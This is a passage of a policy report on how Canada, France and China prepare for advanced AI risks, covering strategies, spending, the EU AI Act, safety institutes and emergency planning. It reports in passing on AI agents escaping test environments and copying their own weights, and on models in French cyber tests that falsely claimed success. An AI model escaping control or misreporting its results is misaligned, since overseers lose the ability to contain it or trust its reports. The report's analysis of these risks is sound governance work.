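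None of these measures protects Canada from what foreign models do. Canadian power companies would face the same attacks from a dangerous open-weight model whether their software was Canadian or foreign. Domestic supply makes it easier to keep working if a partner cuts off access. Early warning, tested defences and an emergency plan limit the damage from an attack or an escaped agent. Canada has put far more money into domestic supply than into these protections.

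### A plan that assumed less time

Eight months before the strategy, a non-profit called AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) had urged the government to start from the second problem. *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (Tessari L’Allié, 2025) says that leading developers are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or outperform people in the real world, and that some think they could succeed within one to three years. Those developers may be wrong, but a government that waited for certainty would have no second chance to prepare. The plan concludes that every responsible path requires a global agreement, because no country could protect its citizens from an uncontrolled system built elsewhere, and that Canada should lead the effort. It asked for four kinds of action by the third quarter of 2026: political leadership, diplomacy, resilience at home and a national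 conversation.

| AIGS recommendation | What the government had done by early December 2026 | Taken up? |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent AGI task force chaired by the prime minister, involving opposition leaders and premiers | Used a 28-member expert task force to advise on the strategy | No |
| Global talks on AGI and a summit by early 2026 | Convened like-minded ministers in September; signed two international declarations | Partly, and late |
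| Domestic compute and more varied supply chains | Compute fund, Cohere stake, alliance with Germany | Largely |
| Preparation for lost income tax and greater need for assistance | Promised to track AI's economic effects | No |
| Stronger critical infrastructure and defence | Promised work with developers and allies on cyber threats | Partly |
| Compulsory labels for AI content and bans on unacceptable capabilities | Promised work on watermarking; no bans | Labels in part |
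| Nationwide consultation on the main decisions about AGI | Collected over 11,000 submissions on AI in general | Partly |

A "yes" here does not mean AIGS changed the government's mind. Ottawa had been funding domestic compute since 2024, and the consultation was under way at about the time AIGS published its plan. Torys' *AI for All* (2026) describes the consultation as a short "sprint" in the autumn of 2025. The government accepted the proposals that also served its economic policy and mostly passed over those that made sense only if AI might become far more capable within a few years.

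The timetables differ just as much. Tessari L’Allié warned in October 2025 that governments might have less than 18 months, until spring 2027 at the latest, to put global solutions in place. The strategy's main targets fall between 2030 and 2034. The strategy includes a promise to keep revising it as the technology changes, but it sets no date for a review and names no development that would trigger one.

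AIGS argues less convincingly that Canada is an ideal neutral broker because it is well regarded and unlikely to build AGI first. Canada's economy depends heavily on the United States, China has little reason to regard a Five Eyes member as neutral, and the Canadian government is now investing in an AI developer. Canada can still bring middle powers together, as Solomon did in September, but it cannot make the two countries with the leading developers accept limits. Britain is also already seeking a similar agreement through the G20.

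The domestic proposals are easier to defend, because several would be useful even if AGI were decades away. Personal income tax provides nearly half of federal revenue, so a rapid fall in office employment would cut the government's income just as more people claimed unemployment insurance. The Department of Finance could use its existing staff and data to estimate how large a fall the budget could absorb and which benefits the government could pay quickly.

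## France: a national strategy inside European Union law

The French government decides how much to spend on AI, how to power its data centres, and how its civil service and armed forces use AI. The European Union writes the rules for companies that sell AI models in France. Since August 2026, EU officials have been able to demand access to a frontier model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk, and fine a developer that refuses. That gives France more legal protection than Britain or Canada has. Yet French ministers had argued for lighter rules, largely to help Mistral, the country's leading AI developer.

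### What Paris decides and what the EU decides

EU law takes effect in France mainly through regulations and directives. A regulation applies directly in every member state. The AI Act is a regulation, so its duties took effect without a vote in the French parliament, and France cannot add its own licensing scheme for the models it covers. A directive sets a goal that each parliament must write into national law. The NIS2 directive, for example, requires companies in important sectors to secure their networks and report serious attacks. On 14 October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron devoted a whole meeting of the defence council to AI. *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* (Loupia, 2026) notes that the National Assembly had still not debated the NIS2 bill in full session, almost two years after the EU deadline.

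France controls its own defence and national security, and the AI Act exempts military systems. France also chooses its own energy sources and research priorities, although EU state-aid rules limit how much it can subsidise companies.

Emergency response is mostly national too. Since 2013 the prime minister has been able to order operators of vital services, such as electricity companies, to take specific measures in a major cyber crisis. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, would lead the technical work. If an escaped AI agent spread through French power companies, the government could act quickly to protect them. It would have much less control over the laboratory that lost the agent, especially if the laboratory was in California.

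### Money announced and money spent

President Macron launched the national AI strategy in March 2018, after a report by the mathematician Cédric Villani. Its first phase mainly strengthened research. The government announced a second phase in November 2021, to spread AI through the economy, and a third in February 2025. *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a report by the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, tracks the strategy's funding. The table gives its figures in millions of euros, with second-phase spending up to 30 June 2025.

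| Programme | Planned | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 2018–2022 | 1,527 | 1,272 | No reliable figure |
| Second phase, 2023–2025 | 1,055 | 830 | 289 |
| *of which* university AI clusters | 360 | 360 | 61 |
| *of which* training in future skills | 200 | 89 | 44 |
| *of which* INESIA, the AI testing institute | 36 | 0 | 0 |

The government originally announced €1.5 billion of state money for the second phase. By mid-2025 it had paid out 19% of that. Its February 2025 press kit, *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (Gouvernement français, 2025), counted more than €2.5 billion invested since 2018. The planned sums in the table total €2.58 billion and the commitments only €2.1 billion, so ministers appear to have counted plans as investments. A 2026 report by the Sénat put the cost at €2.4 billion. Commitments to all AI projects in the France 2030 investment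 programme, a broader category, reached €3.4 billion by the end of 2024.

The government announced the university clusters in November 2021 but committed no money to them until three years later. ChatGPT, which the planners had not anticipated, came out in between. Officials responded by cutting some programmes and assigning €136 million to generative AI, a field in which France had only one developer at the start of 2023. Spending lagged behind the new priorities, partly because investments above €15 million needed the prime minister's approval, which took several months.

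In March 2024 a commission chaired by Anne Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion recommended far more spending, about €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. The second phase of the strategy committed an average of €280 million a year, though it covered less than the commission's proposals did.

The auditors also found that the government had started the third phase without properly evaluating the earlier ones or comparing its policies with those of other countries. Some of the money presented as new was not, including €170 million for cloud services and computing that already belonged to another plan. The audit came before Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced €655 million in June 2026, an amount equal to 62% of the second phase's planned budget.

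The auditors wanted a secretariat under the prime minister to run AI policy by the end of 2025. At the time, the national coordinator worked with little more than one deputy. In a written question to ministers in July 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (Valentin), Antoine Valentin, an opposition member of the National Assembly, said that even the coordinator's post had been vacant for eight months, until March. He attributes this finding to the November 2025 audit, which came out too early to have covered the whole period.

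Workers and ordinary businesses got little from the second phase, although its stated aim was to spread AI through the economy. Direct help for companies adopting AI received €10 million, or 1% of the budget. In the first phase, the government had planned €128 million for higher education below doctoral level but committed none of it. The *Osez l'IA* ("Dare to use AI") plan, published in July 2025, set a target of training 15 million professionals by 2030. The labour ministry and Inria, the national computing research institute, run a laboratory that studies AI's effects on work. The Cour des comptes concluded that France had still not caught up in adapting education and training, and asked the government to better anticipate changes in employment. Like Britain's programmes, these would do little for people whose jobs disappeared.

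### Mistral and nuclear-powered data centres

Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. The company is the government's main hope for a domestic AI supplier. It publishes the weights of many of its models, so a ministry can keep a copy on its own machines, and no supplier can withdraw that copy.

In June 2026 the government began extending several French tools to the whole civil service, while barring officials from using services such as ChatGPT (Imperatrice, *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires*, 2026). Lecornu said France should not depend on partners who could cut off its access (Modern Ghana, *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*, 2026). His concern was reasonable, because American officials had by then shown that they could restrict who used a frontier model. Britain, by contrast, will use OpenAI's and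 Anthropic's models in its new biosecurity laboratory. French officials gain more control over their data and their supply of tools, but may have to work with weaker models.

Valentin objects that Mistral's main investors are not European. That described its early backers better than its position after September 2025, when the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML invested €1.3 billion and became its largest shareholder. The deputy's stronger objection is that the government promised all public employees a "sovereign" assistant by the end of 2026, but by July had not disclosed whose servers would host it. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) points out that even a locally hosted model may depend on foreign chips, software or updates. A better test of independence is whether a ministry could change supplier without interrupting its services.

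France has a clearer advantage in electricity. Nuclear reactors supply about two-thirds of the country's electricity, and in 2024 it exported a net 89 terawatt-hours. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Macron used this surplus to attract data centres and announced €109 billion of private investment over the coming years. One project is a campus with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, about the output of a large reactor. Running at full power all year, it would use 12.3 terawatt-hours, or 14% of the 2024 exports. The campus would draw from the national grid, so France does not need to build a reactor for it first.

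The €109 billion is what investors have promised, not public spending or completed construction. Much of the project also still depends on foreigners. The partners in the campus are an Emirati fund, the American chipmaker Nvidia, Mistral and the French public investment bank Bpifrance. Even so, having the machines in France would make them easier to switch off in an emergency.

### INESIA: an institute made from existing bodies

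The government inaugurated INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, ten days before the summit. The institute brings together staff from ANSSI, Inria, the national metrology laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government team that provides technical expertise to digital regulators. The government did not create a new legal entity for it. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise directorate jointly steer the institute.

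This was a quick way to assemble expertise. LNE (2025) alone reports more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years, in areas such as language processing, image processing and robotics. But that experience does not necessarily carry over to frontier models, which can do many things their testers did not think to look for. The economy ministry also promotes the French AI industry, so it could find an unfavourable result about Mistral awkward.

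The government planned to spend €36 million on evaluation and security work, but by 30 June 2025 it had committed none of it and had not chosen a body to manage the funds. In autumn 2026 Inria launched a separate €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Both sums are much smaller than what Britain's institute received in the October 2026 Budget alone.

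INESIA presented its work at a public event on 7 December 2026. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four subjects: cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive biological and chemical knowledge, and the manipulation of information. For the last, researchers measured models' positions on narratives in public debate. The French state has a particular interest in this work because another of its services, Viginum, tracks foreign interference online.

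ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on cyber capabilities at the same time. Their tests included security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and a replica of a road tunnel. Boero (2026), in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, reports that AI models took control of the tunnel's ventilation fans, but that their output also included false claims of success. Such claims could waste the time of attackers and of defenders using AI to look for flaws. Testers who relied on a model's own account of its results would overestimate its abilities.

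The institute took almost two years to reach this point. In 2027 it plans to develop better testing methods, build French expertise in attacking models' safeguards, work on diagnosing incidents, and cooperate more closely with foreign institutes. Its plans don't include early access to unreleased models, but INESIA may not need to negotiate for that if it can work with the EU's AI Office, which now has legal power to demand access. This would resemble the split between testers and regulator that British MPs recommended.

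### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the products built on them. A developer works through the rules in roughly this order.

1. It checks whether its model is general-purpose. European Commission guidelines from July 2025 use a rough test: training took more than 10²³ computing operations, and the model can generate language, or turn text into images or video.
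2. If so, the developer must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models under a free licence escape the first two duties unless they pose systemic risk.
3. It checks for systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.
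4. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must test it, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or tampering.

The higher threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer knows it before training ends, but it is an imperfect guide to danger. A small model trained with better methods may be more capable than an older one that used far more compute, so it matters that the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

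A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can comply. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A developer that signs must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks before releasing it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, while Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the law and show its compliance in another way.

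The code also sets deadlines for a company's first report on a serious incident: two days if its model contributes to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The code is more likely than California's law to cover an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, because its cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of a company's control. But the Act's duties depend on a company placing a model on the EU market. The summer's escapes happened during internal testing or use, and it is less certain that the duties apply to a model used only in those ways.

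Most of these duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, require access to a model, and test it or appoint experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. If a model's weights are open, a recall could only stop the company from distributing it further.

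These powers address several of the gaps that MPs found in British law. The powers belong to the AI Office, so a French regulator could not fine a developer for breaking the rules on general-purpose models and would have to take its evidence to the AI Office in Brussels.

The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules due to take effect in August 2026 for "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The change did not postpone the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

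### France's case for lighter rules

During the final negotiations in November 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing legal duties for developers of AI models. They proposed that the law regulate the uses of AI and that model developers follow codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The three countries held about 47% of the EU's population. Blocking a law in the Council of the EU, where member states vote, takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the population, so one more ally would have been enough. The three governments eventually accepted the two-level system of duties.

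Macron kept objecting after negotiators reached a deal that December, arguing that Europe would regulate technologies it no longer produced while its competitors faced fewer restrictions. Mistral was an example of a company that strict rules could burden. It was young, had fewer lawyers and testers than Google, and had released its first important models only months earlier. Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules. His ties to the company gave other countries a reason to doubt that France was considering only the public interest, though they do not make the economic argument wrong.

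The argument was weaker for the systemic-risk rules than for the Act as a whole. Those rules apply to few companies, and testing a model for help with cyberattacks costs little compared with training it. But they do reach Mistral, whose 2024 model Mistral Large 2 was at about twice the compute threshold, according to outside estimates. A revenue threshold like California's might have protected a young company with less risk to the public than exempting all frontier developers. It would also have exempted a small company's dangerous model, which the European approach avoids.

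France kept pressing for relief after the law passed. In November 2025, it and Germany called for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. France has still supported some forms of oversight. INESIA's work supports enforcement of the Act, and Macron later sought international cooperation on testing. France has consistently preferred public expertise and voluntary standards, with fewer legal duties that could slow a French competitor.

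### Two readings of the Paris summit

That preference also influenced the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. France and India chaired the summit, which continued the series Britain had started at Bletchley Park. They expanded the agenda beyond the risks of frontier AI to cover the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trustworthy AI, and global governance.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who attended the summit, thinks this change pushed safety aside. In RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, he says organisations presented their work on emerging threats in hotels around Paris because the main programme had no room for it. Organisers moved discussion of the International AI Safety Report to a back room, and speakers dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Macron's investment announcement set the tone for the summit, and the final declaration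 made no firm commitments on frontier models.

French politicians and auditors gave a more favourable account. Delegates came from more than 100 countries, and about 60 countries signed the declaration, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. Only 28 countries and the EU had signed the Bletchley Declaration. Minutes from a committee of the Assemblée nationale record satisfaction that so many countries had endorsed open, inclusive and ethical AI. The summit also launched Current AI, a public-interest AI foundation, and a coalition on AI's environmental effects. Countries without a frontier developer have good reason to discuss access, energy and jobs, which the narrower Bletchley agenda had largely left to other meetings.

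Both accounts are accurate, but they describe different results. The summit roughly doubled the number of signatories, but the United States, the main host of frontier developers, and Britain, which has the most experienced government testers, refused to sign. Britain complained that the text did not adequately address national security or offer enough practical clarity on global governance. Losing these two countries mattered more for preparedness than gaining other signatories, because more signatures on a general statement do not help a government detect or contain a dangerous model.

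France was only partly responsible. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had not come to discuss AI safety, and a stricter declaration would not have won his support. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself credits France with bringing the United States and China to the same meeting and recommends handling extreme risks in a separate, smaller process. The organisers could have done that in Paris by giving the safety discussions their own formal programme.

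### The G7 presidency and the Paris call

France had another chance to influence international policy in 2026, when it held the G7 presidency and hosted the group's leaders at Évian in June. In February, Macron had told an AI summit in New Delhi that protecting children from AI and digital abuse would be a priority. Child protection was easier for the American government to support than limits on developers, but it did little to prepare countries for cyberattacks or loss of control over AI.

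Macron turned to those dangers after the summer's escapes. Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that he had invited researchers and industry to the Élysée Palace on 9 November to discuss AI safety. The Paris call, which Canada signed that day, covers risks including loss of control. Speakers at Macron's summit less than two years earlier had dismissed the most extreme version of that risk.

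The call did not become a G7 policy, because three of the group's seven members were not among its first signatories. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) presents safety as a field where France seeks influence despite being far behind the United States and China in building models. Britain is pursuing a similar role with its proposed Manchester Compact. Unless the two governments agree on common tests and reporting formats, developers could sign both agreements and still report results that officials cannot compare.

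## China: registration, standards and emergency planning under state direction

The Chinese government can stop a company from offering a chatbot to the public, a power that British and American testers lack. Before launch, the company must test its service against a national standard and register it with the internet regulator. These checks mostly concern political and social content. Guidance documents cover hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, but companies have few binding duties related to those risks. In October 2026 the commerce ministry began using export rules to regulate some dangerous AI technologies.

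### Who makes AI policy

The Communist Party leadership sets priorities, and the State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns them into plans. Ministries and agencies then write most of the detailed rules, often jointly.

| Body | Main role in AI |
|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates online content and registers generative AI services |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Plans the economy and coordinates AI adoption |
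| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Supports the AI and chip industries |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Funds research and helps decide which technologies companies may export |
| Ministry of Commerce | Runs export controls |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | Oversees national standards and promotes Chinese proposals abroad |
| Provincial and city governments | Handle first applications, subsidise computing and run trials |

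The CAC is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs, so the same officials serve the party and regulate companies. It can issue binding measures with other agencies without waiting for the national legislature, which is one reason China has many AI rules but no general AI law. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI Governance in China* describes the result as a patchwork of laws, regulations, policies and standards.

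### What a developer must do before launch

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but exempts companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include most chatbots, go through roughly these steps.

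1. The provider checks its training data. The national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), tells it not to collect from a source if more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful. Staff then inspect at least 4,000 random items from the finished dataset, and at least 96% must pass.
2. It tests the model's answers. The provider writes at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs a list of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95% of them. On another list of at least 500 harmless questions, it may refuse no more than 5%.
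3. It sends a security assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, with its question lists and the keywords it blocks. Officials can try out the service themselves before they pass the application to Beijing.
4. It registers the service. A company that builds an app on somebody else's registered model follows a simpler provincial procedure.
5. It files a description of its algorithm within ten working days of launch.
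6. It labels what the service produces. Since September 2025, providers have had to add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn users.
7. It keeps watch after launch. When it finds illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities.

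Chinese law treats the registration as a filing, but in practice it works like a licence, because officials can send an application back and the provider cannot lawfully launch until it is registered. The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified in 2026, driven by the labelling duties and new sector-specific rules.

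### The 31 risks

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", including inciting subversion, damaging the national image and promoting terrorism or obscenity. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial misconduct and seven concern people's rights, such as privacy. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

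A provider needs at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the others. That makes (17 × 50) + (14 × 20) = 1,130 questions, and the provider can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The harmless questions must include some about China's political system, history and culture, so a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political.

No risk on the list is specifically about writing malware, designing a pathogen or escaping human control. Officials could treat some malware or pathogen questions as matters of national security or terrorism. Under an earlier version of the standard, developers were also supposed to pay attention to long-term risks such as self-replication and help with biological weapons. But a provider could pass the tests without measuring whether its model can do any of these things.

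The exemption for private use leaves a larger gap. A company could train a powerful hacking model and run it on its own servers for months without registering it, while a start-up would have to register a public poetry chatbot. The summer's escapes from American and British test environments happened during the kind of private testing that the Chinese measures exempt.

China's registration system requires a check before public release, which the UK has so far only discussed. Regulators could add tests of dangerous abilities by revising a standard, without setting up a new legal process. They would need testers who could judge the results, because a keyword list does not show whether a model can hack into a power station.

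### Binding rules and guidance

Chinese agencies publish binding measures, recommended standards and discussion papers in similar official language, and foreign readers can easily mistake one for another.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Binding |
| Labelling measures, 2025 | Binding |
| Safety standard for generative AI services, 2025 | Formally recommended, but central to registration |
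| AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law, 2026 | In force, with no new duties for companies |
| Rules on AI companions, 2026 | Binding |
| Registration before exporting listed AI technologies, October 2026 | Binding until a revised export list takes effect |
| Export list with 23 new AI technologies | Proposed in October; comments closed on 15 November |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance |
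| Guideline on emergency response to AI incidents | Guidance |
| General AI law | In preparation |

A legal reference to AI can change little, as the Cybersecurity Law shows. The revised law added a clause on AI that signalled continued attention to the subject, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. The clause commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring, but it places no requirements on developers.

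The rules on AI companions have more effect. They ban virtual partner services for minors and require parental consent for users under 14 (AI Safety in China, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). Officials softened several requirements between the draft and the final text, which suggests companies have some influence over the rules.

By contrast, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines*, a May 2026 guideline on ethics and safety creates no new rules and collects existing law and common practice, mainly to help smaller companies.

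### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Chinese officials discuss extreme risks most fully in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, has published a version every September since 2024. It released the third on 14 September 2026 after working with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. A report on the release by the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), describes the same three-part approach as before: classify the risks, match them with technical measures, and add wider governance. The new version updates the risk list, and China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) discusses its treatment of AI agents.

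The 2025 version had already moved well beyond content, covering the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and adding a principle on preventing loss of control. According to China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory said in a commentary on the CAC's website that the aim had grown from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Wang included humanity's long-term survival among the things the framework was meant to protect. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* reports that the framework also gave technical recommendations for each stage from development to use.

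A company that ignores China's AI Safety Governance Framework faces no penalty under it. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called the first version a governance "toolbox". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks the second could preview future standards and perhaps regulations. That has begun to happen with AI agents. A major standards body has published a 90-page report that identifies 11 threats from them and proposes eight new standards. None of this yet requires developers to withhold a dangerous model.

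Official opinion on loss of control is also divided. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, one large state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI might escape human control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. By September 2026, the newsletter had reported in the headline of brief 28 that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks.

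### China's safety institutes

China's nearest counterpart to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It launched in February 2025, at the time of the Paris summit, as a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. France assembled INESIA in a similar way, but CnAISDA has a weaker public identity and mostly represents Chinese experts internationally.

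Its members do the technical work under their own names. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for frontier risks. Under it, developers should strengthen the safeguards on a model that crosses a "yellow line" and should not release one that crosses a "red line" until they have reduced the risk. The laboratory's first tests covered subjects including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. In these tests, several models crossed yellow lines and none crossed a red one.

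Later results were less reassuring. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen several-fold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. China therefore has people who can look for dangerous abilities and publish unwelcome findings.

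As far as the public record shows, China has no routine process through which these experts examine the strongest models before release and can delay one. The authorities began building a safety benchmark for AI models in July 2026, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). The benchmark addresses data leaks and hallucinations, meaning false output that a model presents as fact. Those faults matter to ordinary users, but a model without them could still be very capable at hacking.

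Some companies have started to take voluntary precautions. Concordia AI's briefs from autumn 2026 mention a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, limits on offensive cyber use of the Kimi models and a new safety department at ByteDance.

### An AI emergency in China

The State Council's revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI safety risks among those that officials should prepare for. Chinese emergency planning has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* points out that officials have not yet worked out how prevention and warning would apply to advanced AI. It suggests that developers test models for dangerous abilities before release and decide in advance which safeguards each result would require. TC260 has published a non-binding guideline on how companies should respond to AI incidents.

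The response phase is much stronger. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and broke into an electricity company. Under cyber incident rules in force since November 2025, the company would have to report a serious attack within an hour. Most other network operators have four hours, and the British bill would allow 24. During a major security emergency, the Cybersecurity Law also allows the authorities to restrict communications in a particular area with the State Council's approval. Officials could order the laboratory and its cloud provider to shut down their machines, and few democratic governments could give such orders as quickly.

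However, the reporting rules apply only when a network is harmed. If the laboratory caught its agent before it did any damage, an official who understood the near miss might never hear about it. Officials can't use their powers against a danger they don't know about, and in China bad news can be slow to reach them. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness. The government later locked down the whole city within hours, but it had already lost weeks in which a smaller response might have worked.

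On 6 November 2026 lawmakers amended 15 laws, including the Emergency Response Law. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) mentions no AI provision in the amendments. At the same meeting lawmakers ratified the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Geopolitechs had expected it to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for safety governance. It may do so in diplomacy, but its stated purpose is to help developing countries gain AI capability, so it would not fill the gap in testing.

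### AI Plus, the five-year plan and jobs

China sets far more detailed targets for AI adoption than for AI safety. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 aims to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets for the use of "new-generation" smart devices and AI agents are more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan does not define how to calculate these percentages, so local governments can be generous when they report success.

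The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues these aims. The party's October 2025 proposal for the plan called for full implementation of AI Plus, better AI laws and ethical rules, and "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Xinhua's review of the month's AI news, *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), reports that the NDRC set out its next steps at a briefing on 3 November 2026. The NDRC said it would concentrate first on dangerous work such as mining, work at height and disaster rescue, and continue building national centres where manufacturers, power companies, transport operators and hospitals can try out AI before wider use.

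Official progress figures need careful interpretation. In November the industry ministry and other agencies named 34 advanced factories that together run more than 1,000 industrial AI agents and process over 300 million tokens a day. Tokens are the fragments of text or other data that a model reads and writes. The average is about 9 million tokens a day per factory, which is modest for a large plant. The agencies chose these factories as examples for others to follow, so we can infer little from them about ordinary factories.

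The government has said less about people whose jobs disappear. The AI Plus plan calls for assessments of employment risks, and officials said in November that they would monitor displacement and protect affected workers, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). Labour law already gives some protection. In a case that Beijing officials publicised in December 2025, arbitrators found that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker simply because AI had taken over the job. Such rulings would slow layoffs but would not help graduates whom companies never hired. Unemployment insurance covers only about a third of workers, so a sudden fall in employment would leave many families without support.

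### Chip shortages

China depends on other countries mainly for hardware. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to Chinese developers in late 2022. In October the United States restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. The United States has changed the controls many times since, but Chinese companies still cannot buy these products freely.

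Beijing has responded by paying for substitutes. It set up a third national chip fund in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about US$47 billion) and has promoted Huawei's AI chips. In 2025 it discouraged companies from buying the weaker chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell them, and told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. This policy guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers and makes future American controls less damaging. It also worsens the shortage for now, because AI developers must use chips that are slower or harder to program.

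Chinese developers remain close to the frontier despite the shortage. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese models about three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. It also notes that DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million hours of chip time for its V3 model of December 2024. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's threshold, so an efficient Chinese model can stay below both.

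A lag of a few months leaves governments little time to prepare. Chinese officials can watch what American models do and expect similar abilities in Chinese models soon afterwards. Other governments can expect those abilities in open-weight models, because leading Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models.

### Open weights and the October export rules

China checks chatbots for political content, yet it allows companies to publish their models openly. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* explains that open models reduce the effect of American chip controls, bring more developers to Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in developing countries. They also let a company short of chips gain users abroad without having to run the model for them. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight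 Models?* adds that openness attracts investors and talent, and puts pressure on expensive American services.

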